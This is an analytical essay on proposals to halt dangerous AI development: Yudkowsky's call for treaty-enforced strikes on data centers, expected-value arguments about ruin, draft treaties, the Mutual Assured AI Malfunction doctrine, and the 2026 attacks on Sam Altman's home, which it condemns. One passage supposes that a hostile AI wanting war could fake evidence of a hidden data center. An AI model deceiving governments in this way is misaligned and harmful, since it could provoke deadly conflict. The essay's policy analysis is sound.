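A reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing the next day. Online, many people claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to drop nuclear weapons on data centers. Two days after publication, he replied that he meant conventional weapons and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The original wording supports him. But the hardest part of the proposal remains, since governments would still knowingly risk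 a war that could kill billions of people.

### A call for violence?

Yudkowsky's defenders say he was only describing how treaties work. The podcaster Liron Shapira argues that any strictly enforced policy relies on force as a last resort, and that nobody gets hurt unless somebody breaks the rules. Yudkowsky likewise compares treaty enforcement to ordinary law. People who refuse to pay taxes eventually face armed police, but hardly anyone describes a tax proposal as a call for violence.

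Yudkowsky's comparison with treaty enforcement is weakest where he needs it most, in justifying a threat to bomb a country that never signed. Countries usually enforce treaties with sanctions or by withdrawing their own cooperation, and a treaty binds only the countries that sign it. Yudkowsky conceded that such a threat would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he offered Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

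A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, replied that the Israeli strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The United Nations Security Council condemned the strike unanimously at the time. The strike may not have worked either. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons program before the attack and started a secret one because of it.

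Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't fit very well under either "a call for violence" or ordinary treaty enforcement. A call for violence normally means urging someone to hurt people, whereas he was asking governments to announce a rule in advance so that nobody would break it. The proposal still went beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, because the country under attack might never have accepted the rule.

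### If ruin outweighs everything

The article also seemed to confirm a general objection to the ruin argument. If nothing matters as much as ruin, any act that makes ruin slightly less likely seems justified, even a war or a police state. Taleb and colleagues invite this objection when they write that, faced with infinite harm, "we must do everything we can to avoid the catastrophe".

An airstrike is a good test because it could itself lead to ruin. Let *a* be the chance that a data center leads to human extinction if nobody stops it, and *b* the chance that a strike removes that danger instead of moving it somewhere else. Let *w* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *e* the chance that such a war ends humanity. Ignoring any overlap between the dangers, the strike makes extinction less likely when:

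*a* × *b* > *w* × *e*

As in the asteroid case, treating extinction as an infinite loss gives no answer. With finite losses, the answer depends on all four numbers and on whether the aim is to prevent extinction or to prevent deaths. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of starting such a war, and the war has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The strike then causes about 500 million expected deaths and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

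| Danger from the data center (*a*) | Chance that a strike removes it (*b*) | Expected deaths prevented | To minimize deaths | To minimize the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 3.8 billion | Strike | Strike |
| 95% | 1% | 76 million | Don't strike | Strike |
| 5% | 50% | 200 million | Don't strike | Strike |
| 5% | 1% | 4 million | Don't strike | Don't strike |

Yudkowsky is nearly certain of the danger, so he falls in one of the first two rows. The second row shows that even certainty wouldn't justify a strike if the country would rebuild underground or another country would finish the work, because the strike would risk billions of lives to gain a few months.

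The objection has force in the middle rows. A rule that puts extinction first would require the strike in both, although the strike would kill more people on average than it saved. Some people would accept that result because they also count future generations. But the result depends heavily on the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity, which nobody knows well. If that chance were 10% instead of 1%, the same rule would forbid the strike in the second row.

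### Threatening and striking

Yudkowsky's proposal was mainly a threat that he hoped nobody would have to carry out. He wanted it to be explicit because he thinks wars often start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. In a later essay he cites as examples Hitler, who by one account read Britain's polite warnings about Poland as weakness, and Saddam Hussein before he invaded Kuwait.

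A threat can be worth making even when carrying it out is not. In the third row, a strike prevents 200 million expected deaths and causes 500 million. If there is a 90% chance that the other country responds to a threat by closing the data center for good, then threatening it, and striking if the threat fails, prevents about 380 million expected deaths and causes 50 million. But once the threat has failed, striking still does more harm than good, so a government that reasons this way has no motive to follow through, and the other country may realize that.

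A 90% chance that the threatened country gives in also looks optimistic if that country is a nuclear power. Critics of the article imagined China giving the United States six months to shut down OpenAI and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley if it didn't. Americans would probably assume that China was bluffing, or refuse because giving in would invite further demands. They might move their data centers somewhere safer and work faster. If the chance that a country gives in is only 10%, the same policy prevents about 220 million expected deaths and causes 450 million.

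The critics also worried about bad intelligence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist, and a hostile AI that wanted a war could try to fake evidence of a hidden data center. They added that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would first try many other measures, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips.

### Removing a danger or adding one

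Taleb and colleagues don't think a threat of ruin justifies every preventive measure. They would rather remove the cause of a danger, as with climate change, than add an intervention with side effects. In *The Precautionary Principle*, they count obstruction and inaction as important strategies where ruin is possible.

Bombing a nuclear power's data center looks much more like the interventions they warn about than like the removal they recommend. The attack does remove the data center, and it releases no new organism or chemical. But it is also a new act in a system of armed alliances where one failure can set off others, and they say this kind of connection makes the tails fatter. They give Russia's involvement in Ukraine as an example of a seemingly local decision with global repercussions.

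A government that closes its own data centers or refuses to sell chips fits their advice better. So the bounded version of the ruin argument doesn't justify every measure, and its defenders can fairly object when critics say it does. But this limit comes from their views about complex systems, not from the premise that ruin is infinitely bad. Someone who accepted that premise and was more confident about controlling side effects would find little in the mathematics to rule out drastic measures.

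A preference for inaction can't settle every case. If a data center had a 95% chance of ending humanity and a strike had an even chance of preventing it, leaving the data center alone would be the reckless choice. People who prefer inaction would need to estimate the probabilities to recognize such a case.

### Treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book proposes a treaty along the lines of the *TIME* article. Countries would gather the specialized chips used for AI into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. The book suggests that nobody should own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. Its accompanying draft treaty would let countries sabotage or attack a dangerous project, but only as a last resort and in proportion to the danger, a condition the article did not state.

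*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a similar plan in more detail. Members of a coalition would also restrict research that contributes to more capable general AI, while still allowing narrow systems. Inspections are meant to catch secret violations. If a country openly defied the rules, the coalition would have to rely on denying it chips and, if that failed, on agreed enforcement measures. The plan starts with transparency and builds up in stages, so governments would get some practice at verification before anyone had to decide whether to use force.

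Other proposals put less weight on military action. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines a ban on training AI with more than a set amount of computing power with an enforcement agency, protection for whistleblowers and tested emergency plans. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips would report their use to an international agency. Countries that joined would get technical help, and export controls would limit other countries' access to advanced hardware.

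Export controls look much better than airstrikes in the calculation above. Airstrikes with a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war had to lower the risk of extinction by about 6 percentage points to save lives on average. If cutting off a country's chips has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting one, it has to lower the risk by only about 0.06 points. Export controls still carry some danger. The American oil embargo of 1941 helped persuade Japan to attack Pearl Harbor.

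Some critics say that no ban could work without a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that people in the 1940s said the same about nuclear weapons. Few countries have built them since, and the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't control anyone's daily life. So the critics could be wrong, but improved code is easier to hide than uranium. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous system needs, inspectors will have to watch more and more ordinary computers.

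### Deterrence without a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that might dominate or destroy it. Rivals would sabotage the project first, starting with spying and covert interference, then moving to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the great powers' position.

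To make this standoff more stable, their proposals included having governments agree on what kind of interference counts as an escalation and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Yudkowsky became notorious for advocating the last step, attacking data centers, though here the motive is national security as much as human survival, and no treaty comes first.

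An important difference in timing weakens the nuclear comparison. A country can wait until it sees an attack before retaliating with nuclear weapons, but to prevent superintelligence it has to act before the danger appears, based on its own guess about how close a rival is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that large data centers are visible from above but a breakthrough in algorithms isn't, so a government might miss the real danger or attack over a false alarm. David Abecassis, of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argued that deterrence would need clearer limits, set well before AI systems start to improve themselves. Agreeing on such limits and checking that countries keep to them would require many of the same arrangements as a treaty.

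### Attacks on people

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

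Within three days there was also gunfire at Altman's house, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone fired 13 bullets through Indianapolis city councilmember Ron Gibson's front door that month, after he supported a data center.

Groups that want to stop or slow AI immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. He had no role in the group. PauseAI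 also argued that peaceful movements give frightened people something better to do than act alone.

Some of Yudkowsky's opponents argued that if people really believed AI companies were about to kill everyone, violence would be the logical response, so the belief must be dangerous or insincere. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a belief isn't false because somebody might use it to justify a crime. He also denied that violence was the logical response, because private violence couldn't prevent extinction.

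His practical argument is that a ban works only if it covers the whole world. If one executive or researcher disappears, others take over the work, and if one company fails, its competitors buy the chips it would have used. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. The violence would also turn the public and politicians against the people calling for a treaty.

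Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with working police. A reader who had reviewed the research on protests agreed, giving an 80% chance that violent protests don't work and a 90% chance that peaceful ones do. Others objected that violent movements that win can hide or excuse what they did, and one cited Parliament's war against Charles I as legitimate force against a lawless state. But the attack on Altman isn't comparable to a parliament raising an army, and Americans who fear AI can vote, sue and demonstrate.

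*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98% should be horrified by an act that raises it to 99%. An attacker can't know whether his act will raise or lower the risk, and a frightened industry may become more secretive or seek military protection.

These practical reasons are good, but they aren't the only objection to firebombing a house. After the attack, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and toddler in the hope of discouraging the next attacker. People in a society give up the right to kill each other over their own estimates of risk, partly because those estimates conflict. If a sincere fear of mass death entitled people to attack AI researchers, it would also entitle anyone who shares Andreessen's view of slowing AI to attack the people campaigning for a pause.

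Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force from terrorism by its predictability. Lawful force comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. The victim of a Molotov cocktail has no such choice. By this standard, an announced strike on an illegal data center is closer to lawful force than to terrorism. He gives the example of North Korea, which he thinks should be told plainly that a hidden data center will be bombed with conventional weapons. But the technicians inside may have had no say in their government's decision, and warning their rulers doesn't make the attack avoidable for them.

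The moral objection is hard to reconcile with the strict ruin argument. If avoiding ruin comes before everything else, a murder that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be a duty, and only the practical reasons could rule it out. Most people who fear extinction think murder is wrong even when it might help, so they don't put avoiding ruin above everything else.

### Slowing down by agreement

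The leading companies have since moved somewhat closer to their critics. In September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But AI researchers were among the people who protested at Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading in November, as Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

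On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Taleb and colleagues want, but "adequate" is a much weaker standard than near-certainty. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

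OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticized the measure on 4 December. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push companies toward reinforcement learning. That method trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

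A badly chosen limit of this kind is a far smaller mistake than a badly chosen airstrike, because companies can revise the limit the following month. But a voluntary limit doesn't bind a company that refuses to join or a government with its own project, and the companies that agreed would have a strong reason to abandon the limit if a rival seemed about to exceed it.
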